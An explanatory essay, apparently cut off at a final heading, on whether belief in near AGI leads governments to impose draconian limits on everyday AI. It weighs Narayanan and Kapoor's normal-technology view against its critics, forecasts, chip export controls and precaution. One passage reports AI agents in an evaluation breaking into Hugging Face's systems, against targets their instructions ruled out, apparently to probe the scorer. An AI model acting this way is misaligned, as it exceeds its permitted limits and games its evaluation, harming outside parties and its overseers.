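# Does belief in imminent AGI lead to draconian limits on everyday AI?

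## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Some people who build or study AI expect it within a few years. People mostly use AI today for more modest tasks, such as drafting text, translating, getting help with code and scanning documents. These everyday uses are ordinary, narrow applications that hardly anyone would consider dangerous.

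A recurring objection to making policy around AGI is that it ends badly for the everyday uses. Governments that expect AGI soon, on this view, will reach for controls so sweeping that someone who only wants help with a letter will feel them. The objection is a chain with four links:

1. People with influence over policy come to believe that AGI is near.
2. Preventing a catastrophe becomes their first concern, ahead of the harms that AI products do now.
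3. They place control on what an AI system is able to do in general, and no longer on what anyone uses it for.
4. Ordinary applications run on the same general systems, so the control reaches them as well.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, come close to this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands would require "increasingly draconian measures" as more people gain the means to build it.

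Any of the links can fail, and the first two are probably less closely connected than they look, because a government that expects AGI soon could decide to build it first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for new safeguards and a slower pace of development. President Trump immediately rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China, as Ian Bremmer recounts for GZERO Media. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Trump wrote. Whatever he thinks about AGI itself, Trump believes the stakes are very high, and that belief led him to reject limits.

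### Three things the claim can mean

Some people mean that belief in near AGI would justify draconian limits. If AGI were close and could kill a great many people, a state might be right to impose harsh controls, so anyone who dislikes the controls has a reason to examine the premise closely. This is a question about ethics and risk, and counting laws won't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation looks appealing and possibly necessary to someone who expects superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. But they argue that it would not work, and that superintelligence as people usually conceive it is an incoherent idea.

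Others mean that the belief actually produces such limits, which is a claim about politics. Whether it is true doesn't depend on whether the limits are a good response to AGI. Supporting it would require laws or orders whose drafters had AGI in mind, and some reason to think the same measures would not have passed for other reasons.

There is a little evidence that people's expectations about AI affect the policies they recommend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts current opinion into three camps with different priorities. Those who think AI is overhyped worry about fraudulent claims and financial bubbles. Those who think it is powerful but normal want institutions to adapt. Those who expect autonomous and perhaps superhuman systems give priority to controlling frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), overseeing computing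 power and securing data centres. In wargames held in 2024, players' recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND. The report states that language models drafted most of its text and researchers then checked it. Wargame players don't have to pass legislation, so their recommendations are evidence about advice more than about law.

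Another claim is that limits meant for AGI end up applying to lesser systems. This could happen because a law is loosely drafted, or because there is no agreed test for AGI and lawmakers have to pick a stand-in that present systems may already meet. A lesser product may also run on a model that the limit covers. A government could therefore restrict a translation tool by accident, even if it was right to fear AGI and to act on that fear.

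The claim looks stronger than it is when people treat these questions as one. A critic who shows that a licence would burden small firms has given evidence about how far the limits spread, but hasn't shown that belief in AGI led to the licence or that the burden would be unjustified.

Critics mostly use the chain as a reductio, arguing that policy should not start from AGI because sweeping limits are unacceptable. Some advocates accept the premise and a good part of the conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast very capable AI for 2027 and conclude that it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. The journalist Derek Thompson reaches a milder conclusion for different reasons. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's economic effects have so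 far been unremarkable, but he thinks that AI brings dangers even its developers cannot foresee, and that these justify restrictions on what companies may release. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he leaves the restrictions vague.

Neither position involves wanting to restrict letter-writing. People who hold either one accept something like the third link, and must then deny the fourth or tolerate it.

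Doubt about AGI doesn't commit anyone to light rules either. Bremmer is sceptical that AI will end civilization. He notes that nobody entirely agrees on the criteria for AGI, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has derided it as an "irrelevant marketing term". Yet he wants an independent international body to guard against systemic risks from AI, as central banks do for finance. Strict rules can therefore have causes other than belief in AGI, which makes the causal version of the claim harder to establish.

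### Rules for models and rules for uses

The third and fourth links depend on a distinction that is easiest to see in an example. Suppose two chatbots run on the same large model. A housing association uses one to draft letters to its tenants, and an employer uses the other to read job applications and recommend whom to interview.

Whether a use-level rule applies depends on what someone uses an AI system for. A rule for hiring might require an employer to test its screening tool for bias, tell applicants about the tool and keep a person in charge of the decision. A chatbot that drafts letters would fall outside that rule, even if it ran on the same model as the screening tool.

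A model-level rule applies because of what the model is or can do, regardless of how it is used. The trigger could be a test for some dangerous ability, or the amount of computation used in training, which some enacted laws use as a threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that inputs such as training computation are comparatively easy to observe but crude, since the same amount can yield quite different abilities.

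How a model-level rule affects the housing association depends on what the rule requires. Suppose the developer must get permission before releasing a new model. Neither product can use that model while the developer waits, and if permission is denied, the association has to keep using an older model or look elsewhere, even though nobody was worried about its letters. If the developer only has to publish the results of its safety tests, the rule covers the same model, but the association would probably never hear of it. The fourth link is therefore formally true of any model-level rule, because the rule reaches whatever is built on the model, but the rule may not restrict the everyday product.

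Model-level rules also miss some harmful uses of AI. For example, an employer could screen applicants unfairly with a small, old model that no capability test or computation threshold would flag.

Rules that target particular uses of AI can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a category such as hiring covers tasks as different as making an automated decision about a person and turning a scanned page into text. Under a badly drawn rule, an employer that used AI only to convert paper CVs into searchable files might have to meet duties meant for employers that reject applicants automatically. That rule would burden an everyday use of AI for reasons unrelated to AGI. Such a burden is therefore evidence that belief in imminent AGI leads to limits on everyday AI only if the rule can be traced to that belief.

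The same two authors list the places where control over AI can sit, from most to least centralized: governments, model developers, application developers (in the example, the firm that made the letter-drafting product), deployers (the housing association) and end users (the clerk). People who want to stop powerful AI from spreading tend to put control as high on this list as they can, while those who favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, usually put it as low as possible. The third link in the chain describes a move up the list.

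It also assumes that control on uses gives way. The Federation of American Scientists recommends governing models through security, access controls and incident reporting, and separately recommends governing how institutions deploy AI, with stricter approval for riskier uses. A government could adopt both, and the employer's screening tool would then be subject to two sets of rules.

### What would count as draconian

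Without a standard to measure it by, "draconian" is only a term of abuse. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a usable standard in their concept of extraordinary intervention, which they treat as a spectrum. An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts activity to prevent harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It is also more extraordinary if it limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as by barring a company from releasing a tool because a criminal might misuse it, or if the government bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration or executive order.

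A measure need not have all three marks to count as draconian. It needs a stronger justification the more marks it has, and also when a workable, less restrictive alternative exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing of models before deployment relatively low on the scale and call American export controls on AI chips modest. Licences for releasing models, and restrictions on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), belong much further up, because a government would need them to seriously enforce nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan mention transparency requirements as common ground between people who think AI is a normal technology and people who don't. Checked against each mark in turn, three of these measures come out roughly as follows.

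| Measure | Restricts before harm is shown | Burdens people not responsible for the harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish how a developer tests its models | Barely; it applies early but blocks no release | Slightly; paperwork for developers | Not if a legislature passes it |
| Licence to release a model | Yes | Yes; developers, and everyone whose product waits for the model | Only if the executive imposes it alone |
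| Ban on open weights | Yes | Yes; developers, and everyone who would have run the model for a harmless purpose | Only if the executive imposes it alone |

The last column covers how a measure is adopted, so the same ban can score two marks or three. A ban on open weights that a legislature passed after a year of hearings would be less extraordinary than an overnight order with identical wording, but either would stop a hobbyist from running a translation model at home. The scale tracks how much justification a measure needs. It is a weaker guide to how much the measure takes away from an ordinary user, which depends on what it forbids and to whom.

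Kapoor and Narayanan are also parties to the dispute, and their scale comes from an essay that argues against such interventions. But their definition doesn't presuppose that conclusion. They say precaution is sometimes warranted, and Thompson could accept the whole definition and still argue that AI meets the higher bar.

### How near AGI is supposed to be

Forecasts of AGI now differ by more than twenty years, and forecasters define AGI differently. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive probably during 2027. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is how their group, the AI Futures Project, defines AGI, would exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately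 slows development. The public forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in September 2032, according to a copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki captured in March 2026. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the Metaculus question, describes a single unified system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms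 the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the year by which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

Definitions explain some of this gap, but surely not most of it. The AI Futures Project sets the higher bar for skill, since it compares AI with the top experts, yet its date is two decades earlier. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people who share definitions and data often reach very different conclusions.

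Recent AI progress is some evidence against the slower forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. A model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in the result, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well. Eighteen months of underestimates are a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but they aren't enough to determine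 by how much.

Forecasts of fast AI progress have changed a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. The biggest reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

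## The case that belief in near AGI leads to draconian limits

Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal because both transformed society gradually, leaving people and institutions time to adjust. They describe the future they consider the median outcome but put no probability on it, so a government that isn't sure they are right needs another reason to follow their advice. They spend much of their policy argument trying to give one.

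### Why controls would have to keep growing

Nonproliferation appeals to people who expect superintelligence, because a government can monitor a handful of companies but not everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce it. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and many organizations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can easily afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware are lowering the cost for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but that becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that enforcing the restriction would then require "increasingly draconian measures".

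In this account, a government can end up with draconian controls without anyone wanting them. It starts with modest controls, finds that people get around them, and tightens them. This is a better argument than saying that frightened officials overreact, because it also applies to calm officials. But it assumes that the government keeps trying, when it could instead give up on controls that people evade.

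A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten described an extreme form of these limits, suggesting that a world heading towards dangerous AI on home computers would probably modify phone and laptop chips so that they couldn't train AI. A reader replied that this was what scared them, because they didn't want a lock on their own hardware limiting what they could do with it. A phone that can't train a model could still run one, so the lock needn't stop anyone from translating a menu, but it would still be a control on a device that nearly everyone owns.

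Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would make the world less safe even if it worked. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will run on the same few models, and a flaw in one model will expose every product built on it. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of a model's parameters would do more damage if the government had relied on secrecy and neglected other defences. Safety research would suffer because only researchers inside those companies would have the deep access it requires.

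The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply to the essay, offers a counterexample from banking. A government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups will probably find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides seem to be partly right, because concentration makes a system easier to steer but also makes a failure at the centre worse. How much weight to give each effect depends on whether a government will ever need to stop something quickly, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

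### Why the model is a poor place for the defence

The argument about misuse bears most directly on everyday uses. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses AI for phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. The criminal asks for a summary of somebody's public profile, then for a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A control inside the model will therefore block a lot of honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they leave everyone free to write emails.

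They accept training models to refuse some requests, which they say has reduced harmful outputs and slows down casual wrongdoers, but they object to making it the main defence. They also describe nonproliferation as a mindset that companies can adopt without any law. One of their examples is a chatbot with access to the user's web search history, so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. A person asking an innocent question would then lose some privacy even if the answer were the same.

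Defenders need capable models too. Google, for instance, uses language models to help find bugs in open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made their models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose this help while determined attackers trained their own models. The AI Futures Project accepts this argument for some risks but not for misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions), because defenders would have no system to rely on if theirs were misaligned as well as the attacker's.

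### Reasons that doubters could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise won't work for a government unsure whether AI will be a normal technology or a superintelligence, because a defence against one future can make the other worse. Releasing open models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could let a superintelligence escape control. Nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates the market in the meantime.

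The AI Futures Project denies that the trade-off is so severe. It argues that rules for large companies and treaties between countries reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It calls the charge about open models a strawman, since it doesn't recommend banning open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone, and it expects corporate systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. But someone could agree with all of this and still favour restricting open models later, or restricting open and corporate models together.

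Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests for policy under this kind of uncertainty. First, a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Second, the state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, requiring a licence to build certain models fails the second test, while extra money for defences passes it. They say that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the reasons for the bill convinced only people who already shared its unstated premises. This is their impression from taking part in the debate, not the result of a survey.

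The AI Futures Project asks whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns, would pass the same test. They might well fail, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as bias in hiring, and a rule against it limits what employers may do. Applied strictly, the test would rule out a good deal of ordinary regulation. It is easier to defend the weaker principle that the more a rule restricts people, the more widely acceptable the reasons for it should be. That principle is still a strong objection to banning open models, but hardly an objection to requiring accident reports.

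### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true probability was either zero or one, and more measurements showed which. They contrast this with a 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade, which mostly reflects the many ways events could go. No observation made today would remove that uncertainty.

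They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The usual example is an AI that takes over the world's resources to achieve its goal of making paperclips. They reply that such a system would have failed at much smaller jobs first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important. A subtler worry is that a system could behave well in tests and turn harmful once it had enough power. They regard this as an important engineering problem that developers already test for.

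The classification favours research over restriction. If studies could show that a risk doesn't exist, a government has some reason to pay for them before it limits anyone's freedom.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree sharply about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and another quarter are above 40%. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the probability of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100%. Research might also resolve the uncertainty about harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take more seriously, such as an erosion of social trust.

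*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay first published on Substack under the name oliviahelens, accepts the distinction but puts AI on the other side of it. An asteroid follows one path, which better measurements can determine, whereas what happens with AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it, on hostile users and on behaviour that emerges only in use. This is probably the better objection. Research might show that a particular model doesn't deceive its testers, but a government would learn much less from it about what people will do with the next model. The distinction is still somewhat useful, because researchers can investigate whether today's systems deceive their testers, and the answer ought to affect policy.

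### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor take their alternative from Marchant and Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, while liability and resilience come after. On this view, the first two suit AI badly because the risks are hard to identify before people start using a system. Liability works better but can discourage development, and it is often unclear what caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to include preparing in advance so that a shock does less damage. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

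| Group | Examples | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity for defence and policy | Research on risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government | Still helps |
| Defending against harm directly | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, AI tools for defenders | Still helps |
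| Spreading AI and the power over it | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators in place of one | Might make control harder |

They hope people with very different expectations can agree on the first three groups. The fourth is the risky one, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously for now while getting better at changing course.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on quite a lot of policy. It wants transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and it counts them as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects nearly everything in their picture of AI, but allows that their conclusions about resilience and decentralization could still be right. Its reason is almost the opposite of theirs. It argues that because AI is so abnormal, nobody should slow down defences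 while adversaries improve their attacks. Belief in superintelligence is evidently compatible with several policies. However, the AI Futures Project's forecasters also want to slow frontier development, so they would ask a government for more than the measures they share with Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Mueller and the "One Big Scary Thing"

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the trouble begins with the idea of AGI itself. He argues this in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He circulated a first version in 2024, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarizes his argument as identifying three connected fallacies in disaster scenarios.

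- People suppose that a machine could have a general intelligence like the human kind. Mueller considers this fundamentally flawed.
- They attribute human motives to machines, such as desires and a wish to preserve themselves, and so misjudge what AI can do on its own account.
- They overestimate the power that superior calculation would bring. A system that could out-think everyone would still have to get hold of electricity, money and people willing to do what it wanted.

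Mueller argues that, in policy, the AGI idea collapses every application into "One Big Scary Thing". A tool that reads X-rays, one that ranks job applicants and one that guides a weapon can go wrong in different ways, and different laws usually apply to them. A lawmaker who sees them as early forms of a single dangerous entity will be tempted to write one rule for all of them. Michael Lind makes a similar complaint in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026). He writes, "There is no 'one' AI", and wants policy to treat AI as a tool with specific applications in areas such as medicine, commerce and national security.

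If AGI is impossible, controls that exist only to prevent it are a waste, but they aren't necessarily broad. A government can be wrong about a danger and still write narrow rules. Treating AI as "one thing" is also partly justified, because applications that have little in common now often run on the same few models. This was much less true when translation and chess programs shared only the name "AI".

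Mueller also wrote that scheming and reward hacking had not appeared in deployed systems. Scheming means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the developers, and reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Honigsbaum (2026) describes the agents in *Regulate or die!* as a "fanatically devoted collective" attacking targets that their instructions had ruled out. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

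Mueller's sentence is still true if read strictly, since OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released them as a product. But the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, so the word "deployed" is much less reassuring than it was. He could fairly reply that the agents need not have had desires or any urge to survive, because pursuing a score is enough to explain the incident. That supports his argument about anthropomorphism, but it doesn't make the break-in much less serious for Hugging Face.

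The incident counts more heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example. They expect a system to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusts it in more critical ones, but here the harm started in the less critical setting. The incident doesn't refute them entirely, since they also want defences outside the model, and a company in Hugging Face's position needs stronger defences of that kind.

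A rule requiring developers to isolate their tests properly would now address a harm that has already happened. It would be less precautionary than the same rule a year earlier, and so less extraordinary on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale. People who think AGI is decades away could support it as easily as anyone else.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

What governments may stop companies from releasing became a practical question in Washington in spring 2026. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* said the US government was finally regulating the deployment of AI models, "sort of". Soon afterwards, Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal.

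Thompson begins by agreeing at length with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* he calls one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI. He considers it normal for a new technology to produce bubbles and monopolies, as with the railways and Standard Oil, and to destroy some jobs while creating others. It is also normal for safety to be chaotic until regulation catches up, as in meatpacking and coal mining, and for attack and defence to be in an arms race. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and American unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

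Thompson then asks what follows if AI is not a normal technology. People who expect superintelligence think AI that can write its own code will build a better model, which will build a better one still. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028. If they are right, the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage over the others. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He believes most disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology.

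He takes export policy as an example. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote in their reply, he says he can understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He can also understand treating it as abnormal, which would compel the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He favors treating it as abnormal, largely because even the developers don't know what abilities will emerge.

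One can agree with him about AI's behaviour without supporting the restrictions. A writer in Prospect is "deeply sympathetic" to the normal-technology argument but dislikes the word "normal", because it suggests that AI behaves as understandably as earlier technologies did. The writer's example is a glitch that affected most answers from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, for about a day. Strange behaviour is a reason to watch a technology closely, but whether it justifies keeping a product off the market depends on how much harm it could do and what else might prevent that harm.

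Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May. They begin by separating their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. AI affects jobs slowly because companies have to build products and reorganize work around them. Attackers don't have to wait for that, so average economic growth is no evidence that AI is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how well society prepares.

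Next they consider what treating AI as abnormal would require. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. It worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to replace. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to work on defences. A government that wanted longer would have to restrict open-weight models, and even the connections through which outside software uses a company's model. Everyday users would begin to notice at this point, because a translation service or a writing tool may depend on such a connection.

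Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask people like Thompson where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or let the government limit the movement of frontier researchers between countries? If proponents can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to escalate as AI improves. AI won't be the last powerful digital technology either, so an exception made for it could permanently expand what the state controls.

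The request is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. They don't say what would have to happen before that change, or how far they would be willing to go.

### What the precedents support

Kapoor and Narayanan offer two historical warnings. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime by sharing such information. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would let criminals hide their communications from law enforcement. It imposed export controls, proposed requiring a back door for the authorities and criminally investigated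 a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Encryption is the closest parallel to the fear about everyday AI. Officials worried about the worst users of a general tool, and their remedy would have affected everyone. Fear of ordinary criminals was enough to motivate them, without any belief in something like AGI.

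In both cases, though, the government reached too far at first and the restrictions then became narrower, so neither shows a slippery slope. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a case that went the other way. After the invention of dynamite, terrorism helped expand FBI surveillance, and Americans have largely accepted the increase in government power. Three examples can't establish how often governments retreat. The retreat over encryption also depended on courts willing to rule against the government, and it came too late to spare the programmer an investigation.

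The best explanation of how a slippery slope could happen comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's account of why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is easier because the executive can act alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. It is also more satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may be "forced to take extraordinary actions" later.

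This explanation seems right, but it hardly depends on belief in AGI. A president who considered AI entirely normal, feared cyberattacks on hospitals and could not get Congress to fund defences would face the same temptation.

### Fear and emergency powers

A more general argument is that fear itself does the damage. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and may regret it once the fear has faded. It proposes that new laws be open to public debate and challenge, limited in scope, and reversible. The record on AI is mixed by these tests but fairly mild. Neither Parliament nor Congress created the British and American institutes that test advanced models, and critics complain that the institutes don't explain why they focus on some risks over others. But the institutes' findings are only recommendations. The European Union's AI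 Act passes most of the tests but falls short on reversibility, because it has no expiry date to force lawmakers to reconsider it.

In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate argues that during Covid, governments took the most drastic measures based on worst-case models, temporary rules became lasting policy, and officials rarely admitted mistakes. He expects the same with AI, because institutions reward decisiveness when people believe that survival is at stake, and because officials can justify almost any power by citing a hypothetical terrorist. Lind makes the same comparison in his title, and argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with the threats from AI. He points out that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and agrees with Trump on very little, had both recently said something similar.

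The AI Futures Project gives a different account of the same pandemic. It says that in early 2020 many people refused to prepare because a global outbreak still depended on unproven assumptions, and that by the time those assumptions proved correct it was late. Both accounts could be accurate. A government that prepares too little may later restrict too much, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan fear for AI. If so, Covid is at least as good an argument for preparing early as for leaving AI alone.

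### A case where the belief did affect policy

Export controls on computer chips are the closest example of belief in near AGI leading to draconian limits. Under President Biden, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials were concerned about the arrival of AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The outgoing administration went further in January 2025, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, and issued a framework that would have required licences to export high-end chips and the trained parameters of models to most of the world.

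The Trump administration rescinded the framework, the widest of the chip controls. In December 2025 it announced that it would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, a capable chip though not its best, subject to a cap on volume, checks on the buyers and a payment of 25% of the price. The case for loosening the controls depends on how near superintelligence is, as the title of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* shows. So expectations about AGI contributed to real restrictions, and the administration that imposed them later issued much wider ones. But the restrictions targeted exporters and foreign buyers, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard chip controls as modest.

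Another of their examples, the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, fits the argument less well. They cite it as a worrying instance of state control over AI products, but it grew out of a dispute about limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", and in an interview for Persuasion, Yascha Mounk and Dean Ball discuss autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance as the uses in dispute. The designation may well have been an abuse of power, but fear of AGI doesn't explain why the government would object to a company's restrictions.

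People who reject the idea of runaway AI can also support strict controls. Another writer in Persuasion, responding to a call for a treaty to ban superintelligence, dismisses the danger as science fiction and the treaty as unrealistic. The writer argues that hampering AI might deprive us of vaccines and other tools we need against real threats, but also wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve at least the more powerful of these emerging systems". Compulsory approval before release would be a form of licensing, one of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan expect from people who believe in superintelligence.

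## The case for precaution against unlikely catastrophes

The Persuasion writer who dismissed runaway AI as science fiction still wanted experts to approve powerful systems before release. The two views are compatible. Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at one in twenty can still favour it if they think that a catastrophe is possible and that waiting to find out could be worse than acting early.

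If precaution justifies the controls even at low probabilities, a government could adopt them while thinking AGI unlikely. The belief in near AGI would then hardly matter, and a critic who refuted it would still have to answer the case for the controls.

### Harms that nobody can undo

A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. Suppose people discover six months later that the model helps amateurs make a pathogen. The government could prosecute whoever misused it, but the model would stay in circulation. If the government had instead required tests before publication, and the tests had proved pointless, legislators could have repealed the requirement. It is therefore reasonable to risk some unnecessary rules to avoid a permanent loss.

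*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Kolt (2024), applies to AI the idea of a black swan, which Nassim Taleb popularized in his work on financial crises. A black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and looks predictable only afterwards. Kolt expects AI to produce such events because larger models can gain new abilities without warning, and new harms can appear just as suddenly. He cites researchers who used drug-discovery software to look for chemical weapons. In under six hours, the software designed the nerve agent VX and many other known agents.

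Kolt doesn't expect the market to deal with this. A company that builds AI doesn't bear the cost of harms that spread thinly across society, so it has little incentive to pay for adequate safeguards. He also thought proposed laws, including the EU's AI Act, were aimed mainly at immediate risks.

Many of his catastrophes have nothing to do with AGI. He worries about automated systems that manipulate what people read, distort a society's values and destabilize its political institutions, and he thinks these harms would be widespread because so many people use the same systems. Precautions against a rogue superintelligence can focus on a few developers, but precautions against a slow corruption of public information would have to cover ordinary chatbots, because the danger comes from their ordinary use on a large scale. Such precautions are probably a bigger threat to everyday uses than fear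 of AGI is.

One of Kolt's examples shows how that can happen. Moderators at Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, found that ChatGPT's answers looked reliable but were often wrong. They couldn't check every answer, so they banned all of them, including the correct ones. The ban was a sweeping limit on an everyday use of AI, and the moderators imposed it to protect the quality of answers on their site.

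### Why governments put off acting

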